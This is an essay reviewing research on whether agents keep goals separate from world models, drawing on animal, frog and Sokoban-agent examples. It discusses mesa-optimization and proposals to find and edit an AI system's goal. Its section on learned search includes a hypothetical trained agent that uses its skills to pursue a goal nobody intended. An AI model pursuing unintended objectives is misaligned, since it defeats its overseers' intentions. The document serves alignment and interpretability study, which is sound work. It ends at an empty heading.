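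Suppose the desert animal's left turn at the rock leads to a shady pool 70 per cent of the time and a sunny pool 30 per cent of the time. A thirsty animal values both at 10. With γ at 0.9 and no reward on the way, the update for turning left is 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10) = 9. A model in which the left turn always leads to the shady pool gives the same result, 0.9 × 10 = 9. As long as the animal only ever wants water, it can treat the two pools as one and still get the correct update.

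Now suppose the animal sometimes wants shade. When it does, the shady pool is worth 10 and the sunny one nothing. The true update is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, but the simplified model still gives 9. The animal has to tell the pools apart and know how often it reaches each.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Adding a policy or a function can rule out models but never admits new ones, and with enough of them only the true model remains. But with 20 situations, their result guarantees the true model only when there are 20 independent functions, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A goal that blends two old ones may therefore not rule out any more models. Five goals could leave much of the world out of the model, although one goal can involve several functions if the planner has to evaluate several policies.

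Training a model for accuracy can even make it less useful for planning. Grimm and colleagues show that when a model is too small to capture everything, the one that best predicts what happens next may produce bad plans, even if another of the same size would have produced perfect ones. For an animal that could represent only one distinction, the colour of the sand might predict more of what it sees next than the difference between water and salt, but only the second would help it drink. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, likewise notes that classical methods may model irrelevant parts of the environment. Grimm and colleagues think their principle helps explain the success of several programs, including the game-playing MuZero, whose model researchers have since tested.

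A planner can combine a value-equivalent model with any of the goals it suits, and the model doesn't start a response by itself, so it isn't fused in use. But it can fail the goal test for a goal outside that set, as the merged pools do when the animal first looks for shade. The simulated bacteria that pursued only their goal ended up with similarly narrow models.

### Usefulness or truth

The psychologist Donald Hoffman argues, more radically, that percepts track what is useful and may hardly resemble what is there, because natural selection can act on a percept only through its effect on survival and reproduction. He compares perception to a computer desktop, which can show two files in the same folder even when they are stored in different parts of the disk. In his simulations of evolution, percepts tuned to usefulness drove accurate ones almost to extinction.

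In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) explain the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only if the water is neither too fresh nor too salty. Suppose there are 11 levels of salt, and the payoffs for laying eggs, from the freshest pool to the saltiest, are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog can see pools in only two colours. A percept tuned to egg-laying would show levels 4 to 8 in one colour and the rest in the other, so the freshest and saltiest pools would look the same. An accurate percept would keep the levels in order, with 1 to 5 in one colour and 6 to 11 in the other.

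Suppose the frog also hunts for larvae, which are best in fresh water, and sometimes needs very salty water to kill a parasite. The payoff for hunting falls steadily from 20 in the freshest pool to 0 in the saltiest, and the payoff for killing parasites rises in the same way. The table shows the frog's average payoff if it always picks a pool of the better colour.

| Goal | Tuned percept | Accurate percept |
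|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 17.6 | 11 |
| Hunting larvae | 10 | 16 |
| Killing parasites | 10 | 15 |
| All three | 37.6 | 42 |

With egg-laying alone, the tuned percept is much better. With the first two goals, it is still slightly ahead, 27.6 to 27, because it works so well for egg-laying. It falls behind when the third goal is added.

Berke and colleagues tested whether evolution would favour accurate percepts as the number of goals grew. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that each sorted 11 levels of a resource into two colours at random. In every generation, each agent made 100 choices, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their parent's way of sorting with occasional mutations. A way of sorting counted as accurate if it kept the levels in order. Berke and colleagues left out goals like the frog's last two, where more or less is always better, because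 a percept tuned to such a goal is automatically accurate.

After 1,500 generations, accurate sorting was the most common kind in 8 per cent of the simulations with one goal and 12 per cent of those with five. It was the most common in a majority of simulations only with 200 goals, and in 97 per cent with 2,000. But these goals were random, so many were alike. With two goals, the outcome depended on how different they were. Accurate sorting was the most common kind in about 10 per cent of simulations if the goals' payoffs were nearly identical, 91 per cent if they overlapped by about half, and all of them if they hardly overlapped.

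The last result isn't very surprising. If two smooth payoff curves hardly overlap, one peaks further up the scale than the other, so a single cut between them separates the levels that suit one goal from those that suit the other. With only two colours, a percept that makes this cut is accurate by definition.

Accuracy is harder to define for human experience. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, a commentary on the dispute, discusses the example of people perceiving the earth as flat and still, and suggests that it would look the same to someone who perceived it more accurately. Berke and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only that percepts preserve the order of what is there. This is much less than most people mean by seeing the world as it is, but it is enough to conflict with Hoffman's simulations.

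Their result also depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If the frog could see pools one way while laying eggs and another way while hunting, it could have a percept tuned to each goal. Berke and colleagues doubt that people can do this. Visual illusions persist when people know about them, and a reported finding that hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack vanished when participants had another explanation for the backpack. They acknowledge that the issue is controversial and state their conclusion conditionally. They also say that a perceiver with more dimensions of perception than goals could devote one to each goal, which would remove the pressure for accuracy.

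More importantly, the simulated agents are always given the current payoffs, which they use to calculate which colour is worth more. Every agent therefore has a description and a separate goal from the start, and evolution changes only the description. The simulations are good evidence that separate goals favour accurate descriptions, but they couldn't have shown that having many goals produces the separation, because it was built into every agent.

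### A theorem about capable agents

Each of the frog's goals takes only one choice. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent competent at enough goals that take many steps must have learned a model of its environment. They are partly arguing against Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" can mean several things. Richens and colleagues mean estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

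The setup assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and never chooses at random. Its goals are sequences, such as reaching the pool, then the rock, then the salt, or either-or combinations of sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent takes in a goal and the history so far, and returns an action.

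The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, which means that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and an ideal agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem is that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can estimate each transition probability P with an error no larger than this:

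|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P̂ is the estimate. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it is competent at long enough goals, relative to what is possible.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose turning left at the rock has a 0.7 probability of leading to water. The agent's goal is either to stamp and then make ten left turns, at most k of which lead to water, or to sniff and then make ten left turns, more than k of which do. It must stamp or sniff before making any turns, so its first action shows which result it in effect treats as more likely. The chance that at most six turns lead to water is 35 per cent, and the chance that at most seven do is 62 per cent. An ideal agent will therefore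 sniff when k is 6 and stamp when k is 7. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by subtracting a half from the value of k where the agent switches and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives (7 − ½) / 10 = 0.65.

The estimate is rougher for a less reliable agent. If the agent's failure rate is 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be from 0.55 to 0.75. More attempts narrow the range but require the agent to handle deeper goals, and the depth is already 21 for ten attempts.

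The length of the goals matters more than their number. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at every one-step goal. With 20 states, it could aim for any of more than a million sets of states. Yet we may learn nothing about the probabilities from its behaviour, because for each set it needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely. The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects, so all choices are equally good and the agent's choices are consistent with any probabilities. By contrast, ten longer goals were enough to estimate the chance of finding water.

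The bound is also loose for rare events. If turning left leads to a flash flood 1 per cent of the time, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 allow an error of up to 0.015. That is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could meet the theorem's standard without having learned that floods happen.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. When they increased the agents' experience from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 for goals built from up to 50 repetitions. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. However, these agents planned with a model they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from outside,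 but it doesn't show that agents built without a model acquire one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because an agent can keep its failure rate to one half without knowing anything about the probability of water. If it tosses a coin to decide between stamping and sniffing, it has an even chance of picking the option that turns out right. The best possible chance is never more than 1, so the agent's failure rate is at most one half. Randomness also makes the estimates worse. For a hundred attempts, with P at 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the guaranteed maximum error rises from about 0.05 to 0.07.

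Cifuentes also claims to extend the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment, and shows that competence at goals with two alternatives is enough, rather than competence at every goal of a given depth. So the theorem doesn't depend much on the assumptions that made it look unrealistic.

### Information without a separate part

The theorem assumes a separate goal, as the frog simulations did. The agent receives its goal as an input, and the person questioning it can change that goal at will. A chick that can only run to the hen has no input for a different goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

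The procedure also depends on knowing the goal. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the goal from a model and a policy. Their procedure finds the model from the policy and the goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third. If an unfamiliar animal turns left at a rock, it may want water and believe the water is on the left, or want salt and believe the salt is there. An observer who knows neither its goals nor its beliefs can't tell which from the turn alone.

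The variety of goals matters too. To estimate the chance of reaching the shady pool, the procedure needs goals that distinguish that pool from every other place, including the sunny pool. An agent competent at such goals can't merge the two pools, but one whose goals all concern water can, which fits the result of Grimm and colleagues. The two papers start from different sets of goals, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a capable agent needs a full model.

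Even when the model is complete, it needn't be part of the agent. A booklet could list, for each pair of stations on a railway, which train to board first. With 20 stations, it would have 380 entries and no map. A patient reader could still work out much of the layout, because the entries depend on how the lines run. Richens and colleagues show that a capable agent's policy contains information in this way. They say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model, for planning or for anything else.

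The booklet would do badly on the fact test. If a line closes, somebody has to correct every entry that depended on it, whereas on a map they could cross out one line. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of change, because it assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. Richens and Tom Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. An agent might know that midges and water always occur together and use this to reach either one, without knowing whether the midges would leave if the water dried up.

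An agent can also behave capably with a smaller model than its environment seems to require. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of how the environment would respond to any actions from a model of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. In their example, a hidden coin shows heads or tails, and the agent can toss it again or leave it alone. After each choice, the agent gets an unreliable glimpse of the coin.

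Suppose each glimpse is right 80 per cent of the time. The probability of heads is 0.8 after one glimpse of heads, 0.94 after two and 0.985 after three. If the agent keeps leaving the coin alone, each further glimpse of heads produces a new, higher probability, so a complete model of the coin needs infinitely many states. But if the agent always tosses again after one or two turns of waiting, only a few of these probabilities come up, and a small model predicts everything that happens.

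The smaller model is accurate as long as the agent keeps to its habits. It would fail if the agent took on a goal that required a long wait, such as becoming 99.9 per cent sure of the coin. Baltieri and colleagues caution researchers who look inside AI systems that a compact state that predicts well may model the system's interactions with its environment rather than the environment itself.

The best argument for separation combines the theorem with the number of possible goals, which Cifuentes notes grows doubly exponentially with their depth. No agent could store a response for each goal, so one that is competent at long goals in general must produce its responses from something much smaller than a table. A model together with a planner would suffice, but other compact schemes might too. A network could share some of its machinery between goals and still store the same fact in several places,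 each serving a different group of goals. If such an agent learned that the pool on the left had dried up, it might update only one copy of that fact, and so go right when it was thirsty but still turn left when it wanted to bathe.

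## Views on whether AI systems will separate goals from world models

An agent that stores the same fact in several places, one for each group of goals, might be very capable, but engineers would find it hard to correct. Several plans for making AI safe assume that a trained system contains a goal that engineers could find, read and replace without disturbing what the system knows. In effect, they would be running the goal test from the inside. If the desert animal were a machine of this kind, someone could change one entry from "water" to "salt", and it would walk to the salt. This wouldn't work if the animal had only a habit of turning left at the rock, because it would have no such entry.

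Researchers disagree about which kind of machine training tends to produce, and some would rather not leave the matter to training.

### Learned search

Engineers choose a measure of success for a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the network until it scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider the possibility that the trained network is itself an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the searching was done by its designer.

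They call a trained network that fits this definition a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the measure the engineers chose. In their example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either goal would earn a perfect score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the second goal would still know how to get through the maze, but it would use that knowledge to reach a red object, which nobody intended.

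This kind of failure is possible only if skill and goal are at least partly separate. But the blue-door maze wouldn't show that they are unless the red object was out of sight. If the agent could see the object, it could just steer towards red, as the desert animal could steer by damp air.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system uses from its "behavioural objective", which an observer could infer from what it does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, if only the trivial one of behaving exactly like a bottle cap. They claim that examining the internals of a mesa-optimizer should reveal a search process and a represented objective that the search uses.

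They don't predict that every capable network will be like this. They say the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers are very poorly understood. They also assume, rather than argue, that a system with internal search will have a coherent objective.

### Giving the search a new target

If a trained system does contain a general search process, engineers might be able to aim it. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes that engineers first find the system's internal concept of something they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. They would then find the search process and rewire it to target that concept.

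The plan assumes that the system has a search process that can take any target. It also assumes a version of what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts, so that a suitable target will be there to find.

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one critic doubted the first assumption because of the computation it would require. A system that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in whatever suggested those plans, and changing the target of the search doesn't change that part.

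Wentworth answered that the shortcuts a search relies on can be general too, depending on the surroundings and not on the goal. For example, a search can estimate the length of a route through a maze by ignoring the walls. If the destination is 3 metres east and 4 metres north, no route can be shorter than 5 metres, and the same calculation works for any other destination.

Another commenter noted that the search used by the chess program Stockfish could in principle serve a different goal, such as one concerning the number of its pawns. But Stockfish is strong because it also has very specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win, and these would not help with the pawn goal. They represent a position only in terms of winning, much like the narrow models that Grimm and colleagues recommend for programs with limited capacity. If trained systems resemble Stockfish, an engineer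 who changed a system's goal would get one that pursued the new goal badly. One commenter thought such systems would be hopelessly outclassed by systems still doing what they were trained for, while another thought they could be inefficient and still good enough.

Wentworth's best evidence for general search came from people. Over a couple of years, a colleague of his had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates, and nobody has a specialised mechanism for each of these tasks. But Wentworth added that most people seldom use this ability and mostly rely on stored answers, which is close to what experimenters found in overtrained rats. The critic eventually accepted that a trained system might use a general search repeatedly for smaller problems, in which case engineers would need to change only the outermost goal,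 but still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training tasks.

Wentworth still supports the idea. His update to *The Plan* (2025) keeps the final step of *The Plan* (2023), which is to look through the system's concepts for a good target and redirect the search to it. He thinks the second assumption is the obstacle. He explains natural abstraction with a gas in a box. After a short time, anyone predicting what the gas will do, whether a person or a superintelligence, can use only its energy, number of particles and volume. He has no comparable theory for most concepts, and describes the search for one as wide open.

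A commenter on the update objected that "love" and "humour" may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. If so, a system could have a fully general search but no concept of what people want it to pursue. The plan would then fail, but that would not be evidence against the separation of goals from facts.

The 2023 proposal *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* requires an even cleaner separation of goals from world model, because engineers would extract the world model and run their own search algorithm on it. Its author thinks that, of the parts that would be sufficient for safety, the world model is the easiest to extract. But if much of a system's knowledge is in shortcuts like Stockfish's, the extraction would miss it.

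### Many values instead of one goal

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, first as an account of human values. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, so they become more likely in similar situations. After enough such experiences, the person has something like a friendship shard.

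The Alignment Forum's page on *shard theory* also applies the idea to artificial networks and suggests that large ones could have shards sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. In an interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP (2023) described the alternatives as ruthless pursuit of a single coherent goal or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

Shard theory can keep facts and values separate, though it sounds like a theory of fused states. In Turner and Pope's account of a child who likes juice, a planner predicts the results of various plans, and the juice shard bids for the plans that lead to juice. All the shards rely on the same world model, so facts are separate from values, and only the values are divided among shards. On another reading, each shard has a small world model of its own, so that one includes where the juice is and another includes when adults expect a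 "thank you". Facts would then be divided among shards too, and a child could learn something in one context and fail to use it in another. The two versions have very different implications for engineers, and people discussing the theory often don't say which they mean.

More recently, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* asked how well the theory holds up now that many systems write out their reasoning before they act. One reply called the theory "dangerously incomplete" as a model of people and of future general systems built on language models, but granted that it describes current language models' decision-making fairly well. A system that reasons at length can notice that two of its tendencies conflict and settle on a policy. Doing so might turn a collection of shards into something more like a single goal.

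Jessica Taylor doubts the separation for a different reason. *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) argues against the strong form of the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Taylor argues that agents don't tend to divide neatly into values that stay independent of intelligence and beliefs that improve with it. One reason is that learning can change the concepts in which an agent frames its goals. Suppose someone wants to preserve every species of an insect and then learns that the supposed species interbreed freely. She now has to decide what she wanted to preserve. Wentworth also worries about such changes, and says that a target might stop working if the system handles them badly. If Taylor is right, an experimenter should find that an agent's goals change when its understanding changes deeply, but not when it learns small facts.

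In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Jan Kulveit and colleagues treat language models as unusual active inference agents. Such a model predicts text, and what it writes changes the world a little, but it learns about the effects only slowly and indirectly, for instance when later training data includes them. They expect this feedback to become faster and more direct. If Clark is right that desires are a kind of prediction, the system's goals would be among its predictions, and an experimenter might not find a separate store of them. But predictive processing also allows for models that keep preferences in a separate table, so calling language models active inference agents doesn't settle which kind they are.

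In *Generating Meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, including Clark, Cisek and Friston, argue that living things learn about the world by acting on it to meet their needs. This gives their knowledge a grounding that a system trained passively on text lacks. The argument suggests that description and direction should be less fused in language models than in animals. An animal learns about water as it drinks, while a language model learns facts about water without ever being thirsty. If this is right, experiments on language models should find plenty of detached description and poor performance where understanding depends on having acted.

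### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't infer an agent's goal from its behavior without further assumptions, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Any irrationality belongs to the planner. Suppose the desert animal always turns left at the rock, towards water and away from salt. All these combinations fit:

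| Reward for turning to the water | Reward for turning to the salt | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Chooses the higher reward |
| −1 | 1 | Chooses the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the rewards are |

The second animal hates water and always does what it likes least. Watching it in other places won't reveal this, because everywhere it acts as if it liked what it dislikes. In general, if a planner p and a reward R produce some behaviour, the opposite planner and −R produce the same behaviour.

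Preferring the simplest explanation does not favour the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the second row is about as simple as the first. The third row is even simpler, because every combination has to contain enough information to generate the animal's behaviour, and the third contains hardly anything else.

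Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation of human behavior we would consider reasonable is probably longer than these, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation of their behavior would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

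In the third row, everything the animal does comes from a planner that ignores rewards. But the shortest program for the animal's behaviour could itself contain a map, a goal and a search, all labelled "planner", so the row doesn't favour fused states. The result is about how to label an agent's parts and leaves open how many there are.

The goal test is still useful despite this. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything the agent would do but nothing about how it came to do it. The behaviour of the salt-deprived rats, by contrast, was informative because they had never had a chance to practise it.

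Access to a machine's internals helps with some of this. An engineer who finds that it stores 1 for water and −1 for salt doesn't yet know whether it seeks high numbers or low ones, but she can swap the two and see where it goes. If it goes to the salt, she knows enough to redirect it, even if she doesn't know which row of the table is correct.

Finding out what an agent wants is harder than finding the state that made it act. Suppose a woman turns towards her office on a Saturday, and a brain scan reveals the exact state that made her turn. That state might be a goal of getting to the office, or a habit that led her the wrong way on a trip to the supermarket. A more detailed scan wouldn't decide between them without a rule for what makes a state a goal. One possible rule is that beliefs change quickly with evidence and goals change slowly. But habits change slowly too, so that rule would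 count her habit as a goal.

### Building the separation in

Engineers could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which part of the system holds the goal. Yann LeCun proposed such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One module predicts what will happen, another assigns costs to the predicted outcomes, and a third looks for actions with low cost. Part of the cost module is fixed so learning can't alter the system's basic drives.

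Another part, the critic, learns to estimate future costs. Goals and world model are less separate here, because the critic's estimates depend both on how the world works and on what the fixed costs are. If engineers changed the fixed costs, the critic would be out of date until it had learned again, like a rat that had stored only a number for the salt lever, with no memory of the taste behind it. Such a system should therefore adopt a new goal at once for outcomes that it predicts step by step, and more slowly for those it leaves to the critic.

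*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with no goals of its own. Experiments should show that its answers don't depend on what would happen if people believed them. This may be hard to guarantee. A forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could come to favour self-fulfilling ones, which direct events as well as describe them, unless its training prevented this.

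Active inference gives engineers another way to write goals and facts separately. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) specify an agent by a prediction model and a preference model. They recommend the method for safety because users can state the agent's goals explicitly.

The theory behind the method separates goals from world models less than the method does. Da Costa and colleagues start from a single probability distribution over everything the agent and its surroundings do. They define the agent's predictions as the probabilities given its future actions, and its preferences as the probabilities when those actions are left open. By this definition, the prisoner who is almost certain to spend tomorrow in the dark, whatever she does, strongly prefers the dark. What the agent prefers differs from what is likely only when a designer writes the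 preference model by hand.

Da Costa and colleagues also claim that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit pair of models. Like the bottle cap's objective, these implicit models needn't exist inside the agent, so the claim is no reason to expect an engineer could find and edit them.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, now state in *Active Inference* that active inference keeps beliefs and desires separate. They cite Junker and colleagues and draw a conclusion about governing AI from this separation. They measure agency by empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it observes next. In their example, an agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm has cheese and the other a shock. At the start the agent can't tell the arms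 apart, so it effectively has two distinct actions and log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. After it has seen the cue, all three actions have different results, so it has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave, so its empowerment is zero.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that physical constraints are enough for agents with no empowerment, but that people will have to govern highly empowered ones by adjusting the agents' preferences. Controlling the most capable systems would then require their goals to be separate from their knowledge of facts. But the paper's measure of empowerment ignores preferences, so an agent that liked shocks would also have 1.58 bits after seeing the cue. The maze also doesn't test whether adjusting preferences works, least of all in a network that wasn't designed to represent them separately.

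### Two changes to a hospital robot

For systems that learn without a built-in division between goals and world models, the disagreement is about what happens after particular changes. Suppose a hospital robot has learned to take medicine to a ward, collect linen and return to its charger. It has often passed a laboratory but never had to go there. Engineers first try to get it to deliver medicine to the laboratory instead, by editing whatever looks like a goal. Then, in a separate trial, the robot discovers during a medicine round that the lift is broken.

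| What training has produced | Laboratory as the new destination | Broken lift |
|---|---|---|
| One search with one objective (Hubinger and colleagues, Wentworth) | One edit is enough, and the robot goes straight there | It avoids the lift on every errand |
| A search with shortcuts for each goal (Wentworth's critics) | One edit is enough, but the robot takes poor routes at first | It avoids the lift when it searches, but some shortcuts still lead there |
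| Many shards with one world model | It needs several edits, and a shard that the engineers miss still draws it to the ward | It avoids the lift on every errand |
| Many shards, each with its own model | It needs several edits, and the robot may not know the way | It avoids the lift with medicine but waits for it with linen |

The broken-lift trial can't show whether the robot has a single objective or many shards that share a model. The new-destination trial may not show this either, if the engineers happen to edit every relevant shard. They would have to test the robot in many contexts, including some that its training rarely covered, and see whether it ever went back to the ward. Testing Taylor's view would require a different trial, in which the robot learns something that changes what "medicine" means to it.

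## What has been found in game-playing agents and robots

Researchers can read and edit every number in the networks of puzzle-solving agents, and they have made changes there like the ones to the hospital robot. The most closely studied of these agents plays the game Sokoban. It learned to plan by trial and error, with no search procedure or model of the game built in, although such training could have produced only habits, like the desert animal's left turn at the rock. It isn't clear that the agent has a goal anyone could replace.

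### Arrows on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can ruin the level. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that played on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the board, and the network keeps updating these numbers and carries them over to the next move.

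Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent with a plan would represent two things about each square: the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, and the direction from which it will next step onto it. Either could be "never". They recorded several thousand games, noted what the agent went on to do, and trained probes to predict both from the square's 32 numbers. The probes only compute weighted sums, so they couldn't do much planning themselves. Similar probes given the board instead of the network's activity did far worse.

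The answers, drawn as arrows, formed routes from boxes to targets. At the start of a level, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes a longer route replaced a blocked one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves before acting, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one to test whether the arrows affected the agent's behaviour. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited its network during play, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the square where the long route began. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

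| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit, random pattern | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same edit, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded more often than one might expect, and their success varied widely between patterns. Even so, the arrows clearly help steer the agent.

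### How the agent builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same type, which played on 10 by 10 boards. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one number for every square, and they found that 59 of the channels hold pieces of routes. In a channel for rightward pushes, for example, the number is high wherever the agent is going to push a box to the right. Repeatedly erasing what these 59 channels had stored reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

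Suppose a box is in column 2 and a target is in column 5 of the same row. The network first marks column 2 in the channel for rightward pushes. Its connections then copy this mark one square to the right, because a box pushed right from column 2 ends up in column 3. Other connections work backwards from the target, marking column 4 and then column 3, until the two sets of marks meet. If a wall is in the way, the network puts negative numbers there. The same connections carry these numbers back along the route and erase it, so another route can form. Where two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

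So the connections contain the fact that a push moves a box one square, which the agent can use for any box on any board. Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent to solve a 40 by 40 level by making these connections 1.4 times as strong, which kept longer routes from fading.

### A forecast or an instruction

The arrows predict what the agent will do, but that alone doesn't make them forecasts in the relevant sense. Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict the agent's behaviour, and a probe can draw on any information that improves its predictions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the route. Directly editing the channels for the agent's own movements changed its action 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits made using a probe.

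The evidence that the arrows are instructions is better. If an arrow points right, the agent normally pushes the box right, and if someone changes the arrow, the push usually changes too. The arrows for boxes also meet Ward's standard for a command, because one arrow can produce its outcome through many different movements. To push a box right, the agent has to be on the box's left, and the steps that get it there depend on where it starts.

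An arrow would also be a description only if some part of the network relied on its being true. The part that estimates how much reward the network will get in the rest of the level might do so. Each move slightly reduces the reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably makes this estimate by counting the squares with active arrows. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, the network uses the same arrows to choose its moves and to estimate how long the rest of the level will take. The arrows would then be very like the intention in Millikan's example of the woman who intends to take Thursday's train and arranges her week around the trip.

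The agent does well on an easy version of the fact test. Bush and colleagues describe it replanning when walls appear or disappear during a level. It can see the whole board, so it doesn't have to remember the change, but a distant wall can alter its first move, so it is responding to more than what is next to it. A stricter test would change something the board doesn't show, such as how far a box slides when pushed. The agent's knowledge of that is in its connections, which stay fixed during play, so it would probably need more training to adapt.

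The goal test is harder to apply. Bush and colleagues' edits gave the agent a new route, but its goal was still to put every box on a target. That goal seems to consist mainly in routes starting from boxes and targets. The agent's preference for short routes likewise comes from how routes form, not from a stored number. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

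Taufeeque and colleagues nonetheless present the agent as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and much of this agent's objective is in how its search starts and runs. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that the numbers in the route channels act as a learned measure of value, because they transmit information along a route about whether it is good or bad. The researchers also list several ways in which these numbers differ from an ordinary measure of value. An engineer who wanted the agent to gather the boxes in a corner still wouldn't know which number to change.

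Other agents also seem to represent routes in their internal activity. *HRM-Agent* (2025) trained an agent to cross rooms whose doors opened and closed at random. The paper compared the agent's internal state before and after a door closed on its shortest path, and took the results as evidence that the state contains the path to the goal. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes a newer agent that solves more Sokoban levels than the earlier type, with far fewer parameters. The paper probed this agent for the best solution, as computed by a separate program, instead of for what the agent went on to do. This change is useful because an agent could represent the best route and still take another, in which case the representation would not be its plan.

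### Moving the cheese
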